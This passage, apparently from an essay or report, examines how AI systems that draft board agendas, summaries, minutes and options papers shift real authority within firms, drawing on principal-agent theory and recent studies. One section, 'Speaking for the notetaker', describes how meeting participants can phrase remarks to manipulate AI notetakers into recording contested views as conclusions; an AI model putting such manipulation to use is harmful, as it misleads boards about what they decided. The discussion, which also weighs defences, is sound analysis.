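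The part about persuasion no longer holds well. Language models write stories as readily as analysis, and Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that their recommendations come with a plausible justification. Researchers still disagree about whether these models are good at strategic judgement. Csaszar (2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but not if a chief executive just asks a language model for the firm's next move. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* cites the opposing view that such models aim for plausible predictions instead of causal explanations, and so cannot replace a person who rethinks the problem.

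It may be better to divide decisions between people and machines by whether anyone can check the result than by whether they call for data or judgement. A firm can test a stock forecast every week, but it may enter a new market once in ten years and never learn what would have happened otherwise. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) likewise separates what AI can do from how much discretion organisations give it, and predicts that adoption will depend on verification and governance as well as capability.

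This matters for Gans's result because he links credibility to demonstrated performance. Managers who follow an AI because it has been right before give it influence where it has a good record, but those who follow it because it writes well may give it just as much influence over market entry, where nobody can show that it is right. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment with 976 managers that compared a purpose-built AI system for strategy, a general language model and no AI. Experienced managers improved the quality of their work without becoming overconfident, but highly educated managers gained confidence without any matching gain in quality, which gives some reason for concern. An AI strategist that produces this kind of confidence would have real authority over strategy even without formal authority.

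### A proposer without a career

In Aghion and Tirole's model, private benefit motivates the proposer to work but also leads him to recommend projects that don't suit the holder of formal authority. An AI system has no career and no private benefit in the usual sense. Taken literally, the model implies that it would make no effort, so its effort (e in the model) has to come from engineering rather than incentives.

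The case for an informed board is stronger when an AI system makes the proposals. In the model, the main reason for a superior to know less is that her interference discourages the proposer. Directors cannot discourage an AI system by reading its sources, although they can still discourage the people who supply it with figures.

In the model, an uninformed human proposer admits his ignorance because a disastrous project would hurt him too. An AI system has no private stake in the outcome, and it can produce an equally polished paper with or without the facts. Directors who assume that every finished paper comes from an informed proposer may therefore approve a disastrous project that the model's uninformed proposer would have avoided.

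An AI agent's lack of ambition does not bring α up to 1 either. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. In the two-factory firm, that person might be a manager who runs one of the factories and writes the system's instructions. The board would then face a human proposer with a private benefit, though his name might not appear on the options paper.

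The supplier of the model also affects α. Park distinguishes three levels of control. The supplier trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the organisation writes prompts and designs the workflow, and employees ask the questions. An organisation can change much through its prompts and workflow, but it cannot undo the supplier's training. Managers can therefore keep formal sign-off while the system gains real authority by determining which options they choose from, within limits set by the supplier.

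Park tested this with 20 two-option business scenarios, adding circumstances that could justify a different answer. He compared Meta's Llama model before and after training in values. The trained model was much less able to change its recommendation in response, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate ranking task, the training changed which stakeholders the model favoured. The evidence on the commercial models is indirect, because Park could not compare them with their untrained versions. Even so, a board that decides to give skilled jobs more weight shouldn't assume that the next options paper will reflect the change.

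### When nobody knows α

Both sides in Aghion and Tirole's model know α, but the directors of the two-factory firm do not, and they cannot infer it from how often they overrule proposals. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, with a correction for proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal. In the model, the holder of formal authority overrules an informed proposer with probability Ee(1 − α), which is 3.8% for the board with the AI system. A board that was informed in half of all cases and faced an α of 0.92 would have the same rate, so a low rate can mean that the proposals are good or that few directors are examining them.

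The directors could instead investigate some matters fully before they see the AI system's recommendation, and count how often they agree with it. If they agreed in eight cases out of ten, their best estimate of α would be 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.97, which is too wide to show whether α is above the 0.74 needed to match the planning staff. Boards make so few strategic choices that collecting even ten cases might take years, and if the supplier replaced the model in the meantime, the directors might learn little about the new one from the earlier cases.

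*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations keep adjusting an AI system's authority as they gather evidence about the system, instead of fixing that authority in advance. This approach seems well suited to ordering spare parts, which produces evidence every day, but poorly suited to closing factories.

For strategic decisions, directors have more influence over E than over α. If α turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.8, a board that had let E fall to 0.2 would have its payoff drop from 0.808 to 0.58, while a board that had kept E at 0.6 would have its payoff drop from 0.904 to 0.79. Directors who cared only about the average outcome would choose E based on their best guess of α, but those who fear a bad surprise have a reason to investigate more than that guess would justify.

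They could buy a second AI system to help, although one built on the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes. They could also set aside time for the few choices that guide the rest. Aghion and Tirole treat E mainly as effort spent on the decision at hand, but they note that some of a superior's knowledge comes from past experience, and predict that she will keep the decisions she knows best. A board that has accepted finished papers for several years may have less of that experience, and so may find it harder to bring E back to 0.6.

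## Agendas, summaries and minutes

Much of what directors know about a decision comes from the agenda, the papers attached to it and the minutes of earlier meetings. Traditionally, a chair, a company secretary or a few managers wrote all of these. When AI systems draft them, whoever configures those systems has some influence over what the board discusses and what it later believes it agreed.

### What meeting assistants do

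Microsoft Teams, a widely used program for online meetings, includes an AI agent called Facilitator. According to Microsoft's documentation, it checks the invitation and shared notes for an agenda, and prompts participants to define their goals if it finds none. It displays the topics with a timer and alerts participants when the meeting overruns. It also takes notes, lists decisions and open questions, and records tasks. Any participant can edit the notes during the meeting or afterwards.

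People still supply the agenda in Facilitator, but small design choices affect how they use it. Facilitator ticks off a topic once discussion of it has started, so a topic the directors abandoned after five minutes gets the same tick as one they settled.

Zoom's assistant goes further and suggests agenda items based on earlier meetings, decisions and documents, according to *From conversation to completion*, by a Zoom employee who posts as CSA_Jenny (2026). It can also search across meetings for recurring topics and unresolved issues.

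Diligent, an American company, sells software that boards use to distribute and read their papers. According to *2025 wrapped* (Lin, 2025), the software can turn documents into a board presentation, condense long packs of papers into themes and discussion prompts, and draft minutes from notes or a transcript. In April 2026 Diligent (2026) announced an assistant called AI Board Member, which joins board meetings, takes the minutes, assigns tasks and reminds people to do them. The company expected to make it generally available in the autumn.

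These are the makers' own descriptions, which don't show how well the features work or how many boards use them. But a firm such as the two-factory manufacturer could already use a single supplier's software to prepare the options paper, summarise it for the directors and record their response.

### Questions that never reach the board

Agenda control is power over which questions and options people consider, and in what order. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) criticised other political scientists for measuring power by who won the decisions a community actually took. It argued that people also have power if they can confine discussion to questions that do not threaten them.

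"Two Faces of Power" describes a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but stays silent when it comes. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, or may expect to be in a minority of one. No vote takes place, so a researcher who studies only votes will find no sign that anyone used power. Political scientists call this a non-decision.

Software can produce non-decisions without anyone intending them. Suppose some of the firm's engineers think the second factory could make parts for other manufacturers, but nobody has mentioned this at a board meeting. A system that suggests agenda items from past meetings is unlikely to propose the idea, because nothing in the minutes points to it. The chair can add it, but only after hearing about it from someone.

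The same software could also make non-decisions rarer. If a chair has postponed an awkward question at four meetings in a row, a search for unresolved issues may show it to every director. This depends on who can run the search and who sees the results, which the firm decides when it sets the system up.

### How the order of votes can settle the result

Even when every option reaches the board, the order in which directors vote on them can determine which wins. Suppose three directors of the two-factory firm rank the options for the second factory as follows.

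| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close | Keep | Convert |
| B | Keep | Convert | Close |
| C | Convert | Close | Keep |

Closing the factory beats keeping it with the votes of A and C, keeping it beats converting it with the votes of A and B, and converting it beats closing it with the votes of B and C. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no option beats both of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

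The board votes on two options first, then puts the winner against the third. If directors always vote for the option they prefer, the one brought in last wins.

| First vote | Brought in last | Winner if directors vote as they prefer | Winner if directors look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close or keep | Convert | Convert | Keep |
| Keep or convert | Close | Close | Convert |
| Convert or close | Keep | Keep | Close |

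The last column shows the results if the directors know each other's rankings and think one vote ahead. In the first row, A wants to close the factory but can see that closing would lose the second vote to converting, A's last choice. A therefore votes to keep it, and keeping wins both votes. The order of the votes still determines the result, but anyone who wants to exploit it has to know whether the directors are looking ahead.

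Cycles are probably uncommon. If each director were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or fewer than 6%. In all the others, one option beats both rivals and wins whatever the order of the votes.

Leaving an option out is a more dependable way to control the result than choosing the order of votes. If most directors would rather convert than close or keep, but the options paper offers only closing and keeping, they cannot get their preferred result in any order of voting. This makes the power Bachrach and Baratz described, keeping options off the agenda, more worrying in practice than the voting cycle, and harder to notice.

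An AI system that lists the options by cost does so without favouring any of them, but the list could still decide the outcome in a cycle if the board votes on the options in that order. The chair can guard against this by asking the directors to rank all the options before they vote. If there is a cycle, the directors would then know that they had to keep talking. The rankings would not resolve the cycle, because the three above are symmetrical and give no reason to choose one option over another.

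### Summaries and the evidence behind them

Directors who read a summary receive conclusions that someone else has drawn, in place of the evidence. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called this uncertainty absorption. The directors can no longer judge the conclusions independently and have to trust whoever drew them. Influence therefore moves to the part of the organisation where the conclusions are drawn.

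Suppose the firm's engineers expect the conversion to cost between $8 million and $14 million, and most likely $9 million if the existing power supply is adequate. A manager shortens this to "about $9 million" in a report. The AI system's options paper gives the cost as $9 million, and its one-page summary lists converting as cheaper than closing, which would cost $10 million. Each step reasonably saves the reader time, but the directors don't know that converting might cost more than closing, or that the comparison depends on a power supply that an electrician could inspect.

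Every large organisation needs uncertainty absorption, because nobody can read everything. When people write the papers, a director can call the manager who wrote "about $9 million" and ask what uncertainty the word "about" covered. But an AI system may carry out several of the steps between the engineers and the board, in which case the director has no one to call about them.

AI can also help directors recover what a summary has left out. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests using it to find missing information in board papers and to draft probing questions. In the example, AI might point out that the board paper gives a single figure for the conversion and no range, but it could not supply the range without access to the engineers' estimate.

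Researchers have tested how language models change a text's meaning when they condense it, though mostly not on business papers. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared media interviews and Amazon product reviews with AI summaries of them. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, while one small model did so in 34.5%. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models tested included GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

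In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied framing in news summaries, meaning slant through selective emphasis and omission. Summaries from the 27 AI models they tested often contained more framing than summaries written by people, with high rates in science and public health. AI models also produced most of the framing labels, which the researchers calibrated against 320 expert-labelled examples.

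The first result suggests that AI summaries are blander than their sources, and the second that they are more slanted than human summaries. Both could be true of the same summary, which might leave out the praise in a report and still emphasise one side of what remained.

A test by Microsoft researchers is closer to what happens in a boardroom. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) asked three AI assistants questions about 20 transcripts of design meetings, academic meetings and parliamentary proceedings. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure. The weakest assistant failed on 15.3% of questions, the middle one on 10.1% and the strongest, GPT-5.2-chat, on 5.2%.

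More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, figures that the transcript did not support, or remarks credited to the wrong speaker. An overconfident paraphrase leaves out uncertainty that the speaker meant to express. If a manager says "we could probably convert it by spring", the summary may record that the firm promised to do so.

The failure rates are higher than a user would normally see, because the testing system learned which kinds of question caused failures and asked more of them. In a separate comparison, that method found failures in 7.1% of answers, while random questioning found them in 2.9%. Even at the lower rate, a director who asks 20 questions has about a 44% chance of receiving at least one faulty answer, assuming the errors are independent.

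The scoring also contains errors. The judge was GPT-5.2, a model closely related to the strongest assistant. When Khairy and colleagues checked it on other meetings, 85% of the failures it reported were real, and it found 81% of all the real failures.

### How minutes become the next meeting's facts

Two directors can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what the board decided. One may think it approved the conversion, and the other that it only asked for a firmer quotation. The minutes settle the matter for most purposes, since staff act on the written version. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, minutes signed by the chair are also evidence in court of what took place.

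AI systems now also use minutes as material for later drafts. Schindlinger (2026) explains in *Agentic AI in the boardroom* that Diligent's AI Board Member takes in board papers, committee minutes and past decisions before it advises directors. The company's page *Equip directors to make better decisions with purpose-built AI* describes minutes that combine notes of the current meeting with patterns from earlier minutes.

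Suppose the two-factory firm's board asks in March for a firmer quotation, but the AI notes record that the board approved the conversion subject to that quotation. In June the system lists "progress on the conversion" as an agenda item and prepares a paper on how to carry it out. The option of keeping the factory as it is has disappeared, although no director voted against it. A director who objects will be relying on a three-month-old memory that conflicts with both the minutes and the new paper, which agree only because the system wrote the paper from the minutes.

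Task assignments are easier to score than decisions. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured how often two AI systems matched each task to the right person. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells an AI notetaker. They used an AI system to invent 160 organisations, with 2,126 meetings and accompanying emails and slides, so they knew who had agreed to do what. They tested the two systems, one built on OpenAI's models and one on Google's, with increasing amounts of background material.

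| What the system received | OpenAI's models | Google's models |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of one meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Audio and its own notes on earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| All the background, including emails, slides and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The very low figures for Google's models probably reflect difficulty matching names to voices, since the figures rose ninefold when the system received voice samples and documents. Even then, both systems assigned about a third of the tasks to the wrong person. People usually notice this mistake because someone receives a task they never agreed to, but a wrong figure is less likely to prompt a complaint. The OpenAI system captured 68% of the relevant numbers from audio alone and 88% with all the background, while Google's captured at least 96% throughout.

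The middle row matters most for minutes that are used in later drafts. Giving the systems their own earlier notes made almost no difference, whereas giving them independent material, such as emails and slides, helped a great deal. These results are averages, so they don't show whether a particular error in one meeting's notes survives into the next. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't expect a system to correct its record by rereading it.

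Fluent writing makes errors in a summary harder to spot, and only someone who remembers the meeting can catch them. With audio alone, a judge model gave the OpenAI system's summaries an average of 4.6 for coherence but only 3.1 for faithfulness.

The meetings in this test were artificial, which limits what it can show about real boards. When Porada and colleagues showed participants an invented excerpt beside a real one, participants identified the invented one 56% of the time, a little better than guessing. But even if the transcripts look realistic, the systems may make different errors in a real boardroom, where directors interrupt each other and refer to things that everyone present already knows.

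### Speaking for the notetaker

Participants who know that software will write the record can adapt their speech to it. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", by analogy with the tricks website owners use to rise in search results. A participant might use phrases such as "key takeaway", keep statements short, repeat them, and speak early or when the topic changes. Many notetakers organise summaries under headings such as "Key Takeaways" and "Action Items", so statements that use a heading's words are more likely to appear under it.

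For example, a manager who opposes converting the factory could say, "The key takeaway is that conversion is too risky." Her colleagues may hear one opinion among several and see no need to answer it. But if the notetaker lists it as a conclusion of the meeting, the minutes will show agreement that she did not win in the discussion.

The same technique can make a record more accurate. 365 Community's *How to speak to AI?* advises people to say "Decision:" aloud whenever they actually decide something, so that Microsoft's assistant includes it in the recap. This also alerts any colleague who has stopped listening. The two uses differ in whether the meeting has agreed to what the speaker announces. A chair who hears the word "decision" can ask the others whether they have agreed.

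There is little evidence of how well the trick works. Evron and Schneier cite research showing that language models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a text and can be swayed by phrasing, but they report no measurements from meetings. The advice from 365 Community is a practitioner's tip. A firm could easily test its own notetaker by adding a few such phrases to an old transcript and comparing the new summary with the original.

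Some defences would create new problems. Evron and Schneier suggest, among other measures, that notetakers give less weight to repeated statements and take account of each speaker's role. On a board, taking account of roles could give the chief executive's remarks more space in the minutes and a dissenting director's less. Discounting repetition would also hurt a director who kept raising an objection because nobody had answered it.

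### What chairs stand to lose

In 2025, four Canadian business researchers, Bruni-Bossio, Mescall, Schmidt and Srivastava, published their conclusions about how chairs influence their boards in *Harvard Business Review*. They spent two and a half years interviewing the chairs of 27 large companies listed on the Toronto Stock Exchange (Peiris, *AI risky as corporate governance tool, USask-led team finds*). The companies had average revenues of $3.7 billion (Shein, 2025, *Using AI for Board Tasks 'Completely Bypasses the Chair's Strategic Thinking'*).

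The researchers identified three "power-conduit tasks": managing the agenda, summarising the discussion and reviewing the performance of board members. Each looks like administration but gives the chair influence over the other directors. The researchers use the term "encroachment risk" for the danger that AI will weaken this influence when it takes over the tasks.

Their example for the agenda is a system that allots time to each item based on how long it took in the past. In the two-factory firm, such a system might give 50 minutes to the quarterly accounts, which always take that long, and 15 minutes to the future of the factory, which the board has never discussed. A chair who thought the factory mattered more would swap the two times.

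A chair who sums up a debate can shape the conclusion that directors draw from it. The researchers doubt that AI can sum up a debate as well as a chair, because it may miss a change of mood or something that people have chosen not to say. The chair's reviews of board members have a slower effect, because judging which skills the board lacks influences who will take part in later decisions. An AI system that scored directors by how often they spoke might undervalue one who spoke rarely but asked the question that stopped a bad acquisition.

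The researchers advise firms to identify the tasks through which senior people exert influence and to limit AI's role in them. AI may suggest an agenda, but the chair should make the final decision. AI may also draft a summary, which the chair should review and improve to fit the board's objectives.

The interviews are good evidence of how experienced chairs believe they exert influence, but weaker evidence that AI reduces that influence, because they do not compare it before and after a board adopts AI. Chairs also have an obvious motive to think that their work requires a human. Others who have studied boards are less worried. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on focus groups, treats blind use of AI as the danger and advises chairs to start by talking to each director about how they might use it.

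A board may also have good reason not to preserve all of its chair's influence. A chair who reviews a summary in line with the board's objectives might correct a mistake or remove an awkward objection. A director whose arguments the chair regularly leaves out when summing up could reasonably prefer the software's version.

### Comparing AI records with human ones

People slanted agendas and minutes long before AI. The blog post *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* makes this point from experience, as its author's meeting notes became the accepted account of what had happened. On this view, AI automates an old form of power but also makes it more technical, less visible and easier to exercise on a large scale.

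This reply is right about where the power comes from, but the differences in scale and visibility matter. Directors often know their secretary's loyalties and can allow for them, but they are much less likely to know that an automated notetaker gives more weight to remarks made at the start of a meeting. A bias in a popular notetaker also affects every organisation that uses it, rather than just one.

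A consistent slant is easier to test for, however. A firm can run the same transcript through its notetaker ten times, or swap the speakers' names and see whether the chief executive's remarks still appear in the summary when they are attributed to someone else. It cannot repeat a meeting in this way for a secretary, who would already know who said what.

Another advantage of an AI record is that people can often check it against a recording, whereas disputes over traditional minutes usually came down to one person's memory against another's. This depends on how the firm sets up the system. Microsoft allows Facilitator to run without transcription, but participants then cannot ask it about the meeting afterwards and may have no transcript to compare with its notes. Some boards will choose this setting because a full recording could be awkward in a lawsuit.

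A transcript is also an imperfect standard. In Porada and colleagues' test, the OpenAI system's transcripts had errors in roughly one word in six or seven, and Google's in about one in ten. For anything important, someone should listen to the audio. Replaying a whole two-hour meeting would use up much of the time the notetaker saved, so it makes sense to check only the decisions, the names beside the tasks and any objections. The directors who objected are the best people to check how the minutes record their objections.

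Even a perfect recording of a meeting covers only what people said. It will not contain the engineers' idea of making parts for other manufacturers if nobody put that idea on the agenda. To find such omissions, the firm would have to keep a list of the items that staff and directors proposed, showing which person or system left any of them off the agenda.

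## Strategy documents drafted by AI

A board paper on a strategic decision normally sets out the problem, the directors' options, how to compare them and what each would cost. Whoever drafts it therefore makes several choices before the directors vote. An AI system that writes the paper from a short instruction has to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out, which can include the most important choices.

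### From the prompt to the board pack

Suppose a planner at the two-factory firm gives an AI system three years of accounts and a manager's report that puts the cost of conversion at about $9 million. She asks for a two-page options paper on the future of the second factory. Her prompt does not define the problem or mention any options, criteria or time horizon, so the system supplies them all.

| Part of the paper | What the system wrote unasked | What it could have written |
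|---|---|---|
| Problem | The factory's unit costs are too high | Customers want products the firm doesn't make |
| Options | Close, keep or convert | Sell the factory, or make parts for other manufacturers |
| Criteria | Cost, speed and risk | Skilled jobs, or the danger of relying on one site |
| Time horizon | Five years | Three years, or ten |
| Sales forecast | The trend of the last three years continues | An estimate based on customers' own plans |
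| Job losses from closure | 200 | A range that depends on retraining |

The description of the problem has the widest effect because it frames everything after it. Directors who read that unit costs are too high will compare ways of cutting them, whereas directors who read that customers are leaving would be more likely to ask what the firm should sell, which is the strategic question behind the factory decision. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues, which found that language models can substantially change how broadly and deeply people think about a strategic problem, but do not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

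The criteria for comparing options can leave out a consideration without anyone arguing against it. If the paper compares the options by cost, speed and risk, a director who cares about skilled jobs has to raise the issue herself, without figures to support her.

The time horizon can reverse the recommendation, even though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose that closing the factory costs $10 million and then saves $4 million a year, while converting it costs $9 million and earns an extra $7 million a year from the third year. The table shows the total gain from each option, before interest, compared with keeping the factory as it is.

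| Horizon | Closing | Converting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2 million | −$2 million |
| 5 years | $10 million | $12 million |
| 10 years | $30 million | $47 million |

Converting the factory is the better option over the five years the system chose, but a firm short of cash might have chosen three years and closed it. Even over five years, closing is better if the conversion costs more than $11 million, and the engineers originally estimated $8 million to $14 million.

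The draft's figures can also act as anchors, keeping people's estimates close to numbers they have already seen. If the draft puts job losses at 200, directors may argue for 180 or 220 without asking whether retraining could reduce the figure to 60.

The planner then improves a few sentences, the finance director corrects an energy bill, and the company secretary puts the paper in the board pack with a one-page summary. Each checks what is on the page, but nobody asks why the horizon is five years. The directors receive a paper that three colleagues have checked, although none of the three chose its problem, options or criteria.

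A human planner writing the paper from scratch would also have had to make these choices, and might have made worse ones. But she would probably have noticed at least some of them, because she would have had to decide how many years to put in the spreadsheet. When she uses AI, she can keep control of these choices by writing the problem, criteria and time horizon into the prompt, but she has to recognise them as choices first.

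### How strategy teams use the tools

*The Role of AI in Revolutionizing Strategy Formulation and Execution*, a work in progress by Vuori at Aalto University in Finland, gives the best view of actual strategy meetings. Vuori studied seven management boards in three industrial companies, conducting 78 interviews and observing 18 meetings and workshops. Each board consisted of five to eight managers who ran a business unit and met weekly, so they were more like the people who write options papers than the directors who vote on them.

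Four of the boards became enthusiastic about AI. Their members experimented with it together, arranged training and changed how they made strategy. They also brought in IT specialists, who had previously provided technical support, as important participants in strategy work. The other three boards kept their traditional methods, and members shamed colleagues who used AI. One of the companies had boards of both kinds, so company policy alone does not explain the difference.

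On the boards hostile to AI, one or two members secretly used it to improve their own work. A ban or strong taboo may therefore leave a board with unlabelled AI-drafted material, and its members will not know to ask which choices the system made.

The enthusiastic boards reported faster and better strategy work and improved performance, while the others reported weak performance. These are the boards' own accounts, and success may have made some boards more willing to experiment. Seven boards are too few to tell whether that or a benefit from AI explains the difference.

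BCG estimates that more than 80% of the activities of corporate strategy departments have high or medium exposure to AI, meaning that AI could automate or assist them. BCG sells strategy advice and has a large AI business, so it gains if firms believe their strategy departments need to change. Its researchers used O*NET, a US government database that rates 41 kinds of work activity for exposure to AI, and matched 15 of them to strategy work. The estimate therefore covers at least 13 activities, but it counts one that takes an hour a year the same as one that takes months.

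A task's exposure to AI also differs from the benefit AI brings to it. BCG rates exposure as high for making decisions and medium for developing objectives and strategies. Yet strategy leaders in its survey reported consistent gains only in market intelligence and research, and no material improvement in acquisitions, partnerships or managing the portfolio of businesses. This suggests that AI currently affects strategy mostly through the material people read before they decide.

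### The quality of AI-written plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, compared business plans by entrepreneurs with plans by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They took five successful and five unsuccessful applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and advice. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. The researchers used a language model to correct the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar so that errors would not decide the result. In February 2024, 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing who had written them.

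The AI plans scored slightly higher than the entrepreneurs' plans, by 0.14 standard deviations. Raters recommended accepting 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans and about 62% of the AI versions. The difference came from applications that the accelerator had originally rejected. Where it had accepted the entrepreneur, the AI and human plans scored about the same.

GPT-3.5 is so old that the experiment is a poor guide to the plans current models could write, and it measured investors' opinions rather than the success of any business. For a board, it matters most that the entrepreneurs had already described the problem, whereas the planner who asked for a paper on "the future of the second factory" left the system to define it.

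Researchers have also tested whether AI can judge existing strategies. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors who judged the competition (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had several language models rank business models in two studies of 60 each. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble those of human experts. A planner may therefore get a more reliable answer about which option is best by asking a system repeatedly with varied prompts than by asking once, though neither paper shows that the experts were right.

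In a 2026 working paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde compare newer models' judgements with real outcomes. In the autumn of 2025, they took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, and asked models and people to predict which would raise more. Nobody knew the results yet, so the models could not have learned them in training. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order.

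| Who judged | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

(The paper's discussion gives 60% instead of 67% for the best investor.) Combining that investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a correlation of 0.67, lower than with Gemini's alone.

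With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could still be due to chance. The managers also did much better when judged on their top picks. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that did best, which is similar to the leading models' result. They were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which is mostly what an investor needs. Everyone also judged the projects from summaries written by GPT-5, which may be easier for language models to use than for people.

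This is good evidence that late-2025 models could compare ventures at least as well as experienced managers given the same short descriptions. Unlike in the 2024 drafting experiment, the models proposed nothing themselves. People described the problem in that experiment and invented the ventures in this one. The two-factory firm therefore has more reason to let AI compare its options than to let AI decide what those options are.

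### The Nvidia forecasts

A model that predicts well on its own may still make the people who consult it worse at predicting. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

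Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, whereas discussion had improved accuracy. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. Some may instead have copied a precise figure from the chat.

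The experiment covered only Nvidia's share price over one month, so the result depended heavily on how that price moved. If it had risen sharply, the same optimism would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. No group used both ChatGPT and discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether colleagues would have corrected the AI's influence. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data, and forecasting a share price for a month is very different from choosing a market for a decade. The result is stronger evidence that AI can change managers' forecasts than that it generally makes those forecasts less accurate.

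Later research offers a likely reason for the optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 cases and asked for a forecast. The model predicted an average monthly return of 2.0%, compared with a past average of 1.38% and an actual result of 1.12%. Its forecast ranges should have contained the outcome 80% of the time but did so only 69%.

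In a separate test with weekly data, GPT-4o expected recent stock trends to continue, although they tended to reverse. It did much the same when Chen and colleagues relabelled the figures as changes in a company's cash flow, which is closer to what a planner might attach to a prompt. Their best corrective prompt reduced the problem by only about 30%.

GPT-4o is an older model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the Kickstarter test, produced a similar pattern when Chen and colleagues asked it about the whole stock market. It may have done better on Kickstarter because that test asked only for rankings, and a model that is too optimistic about every project can still put them in the right order. The kind of information probably matters more, since GPT-4o also ranked stocks badly when it had only their past returns, while the Kickstarter models could read about each product, its team and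 its risks. On this evidence, the two-factory board should be more suspicious of a sales forecast that continues three years of figures than of a comparison based on detailed descriptions of the options.

### When every firm gets the same advice

The choices a system makes without being asked may also follow a pattern. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The models mostly recommended standing out from competitors rather than selling a standard product, using technology to help staff rather than replace them, and favouring the long term over the short term. Their recommendations changed little with the company's circumstances, across what Levina (2026) describes as thousands of simulations. The researchers call this "strategy trendslop".

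Giving the system a detailed description of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the research from the University of Duisburg-Essen. For the two-factory firm, a bias towards the long term would favour a horizon of five or ten years, and therefore conversion. A planner who mentioned that the firm was short of cash might still receive a paper recommending conversion.

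Human advisers follow fashions too. The researchers compare the models to a new MBA or a junior consultant, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the problem may just be an old one in a new medium. But a slant in a popular model, like one in a popular notetaker, reaches every firm that uses it.

Switching to another supplier's model may not produce very different ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes research by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. It attributes this partly to overlapping training data and similar training methods. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways to make models more creative. Better prompts produced more unusual individual ideas, but different models' ideas remained similar to one another and relied heavily on digital technology. An AI-drafted strategy could easily replace the engineers' proposal to make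 parts for other manufacturers with a proposal for an app.

However, similar wording does not prove that the ideas are the same. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs that contestants submitted to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The code had become more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. This is a good reason to distrust studies that measure only how similar texts look, but it applies less to Romasanta and colleagues, who recorded which side of a dilemma the models chose. Kaggle contestants also see their scores and can abandon a conventional approach that fails, whereas a firm may wait years to learn whether its strategy was right.

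Receiving the same advice as competitors matters more in strategy than in routine work because the value of a strategic choice often depends on what competitors choose. Suppose two manufacturers can each enter a premium market worth $12 million a year in profit or a budget market worth $8 million. A firm alone in a market takes all of its profit, and two firms in the same market share it equally. If an AI system recommends the premium market to both, each earns $6 million and nobody serves the budget market. If they enter different markets, they earn $20 million between them instead of $12 million. If each chose a market by tossing a coin, their combined profit would average $15 million.

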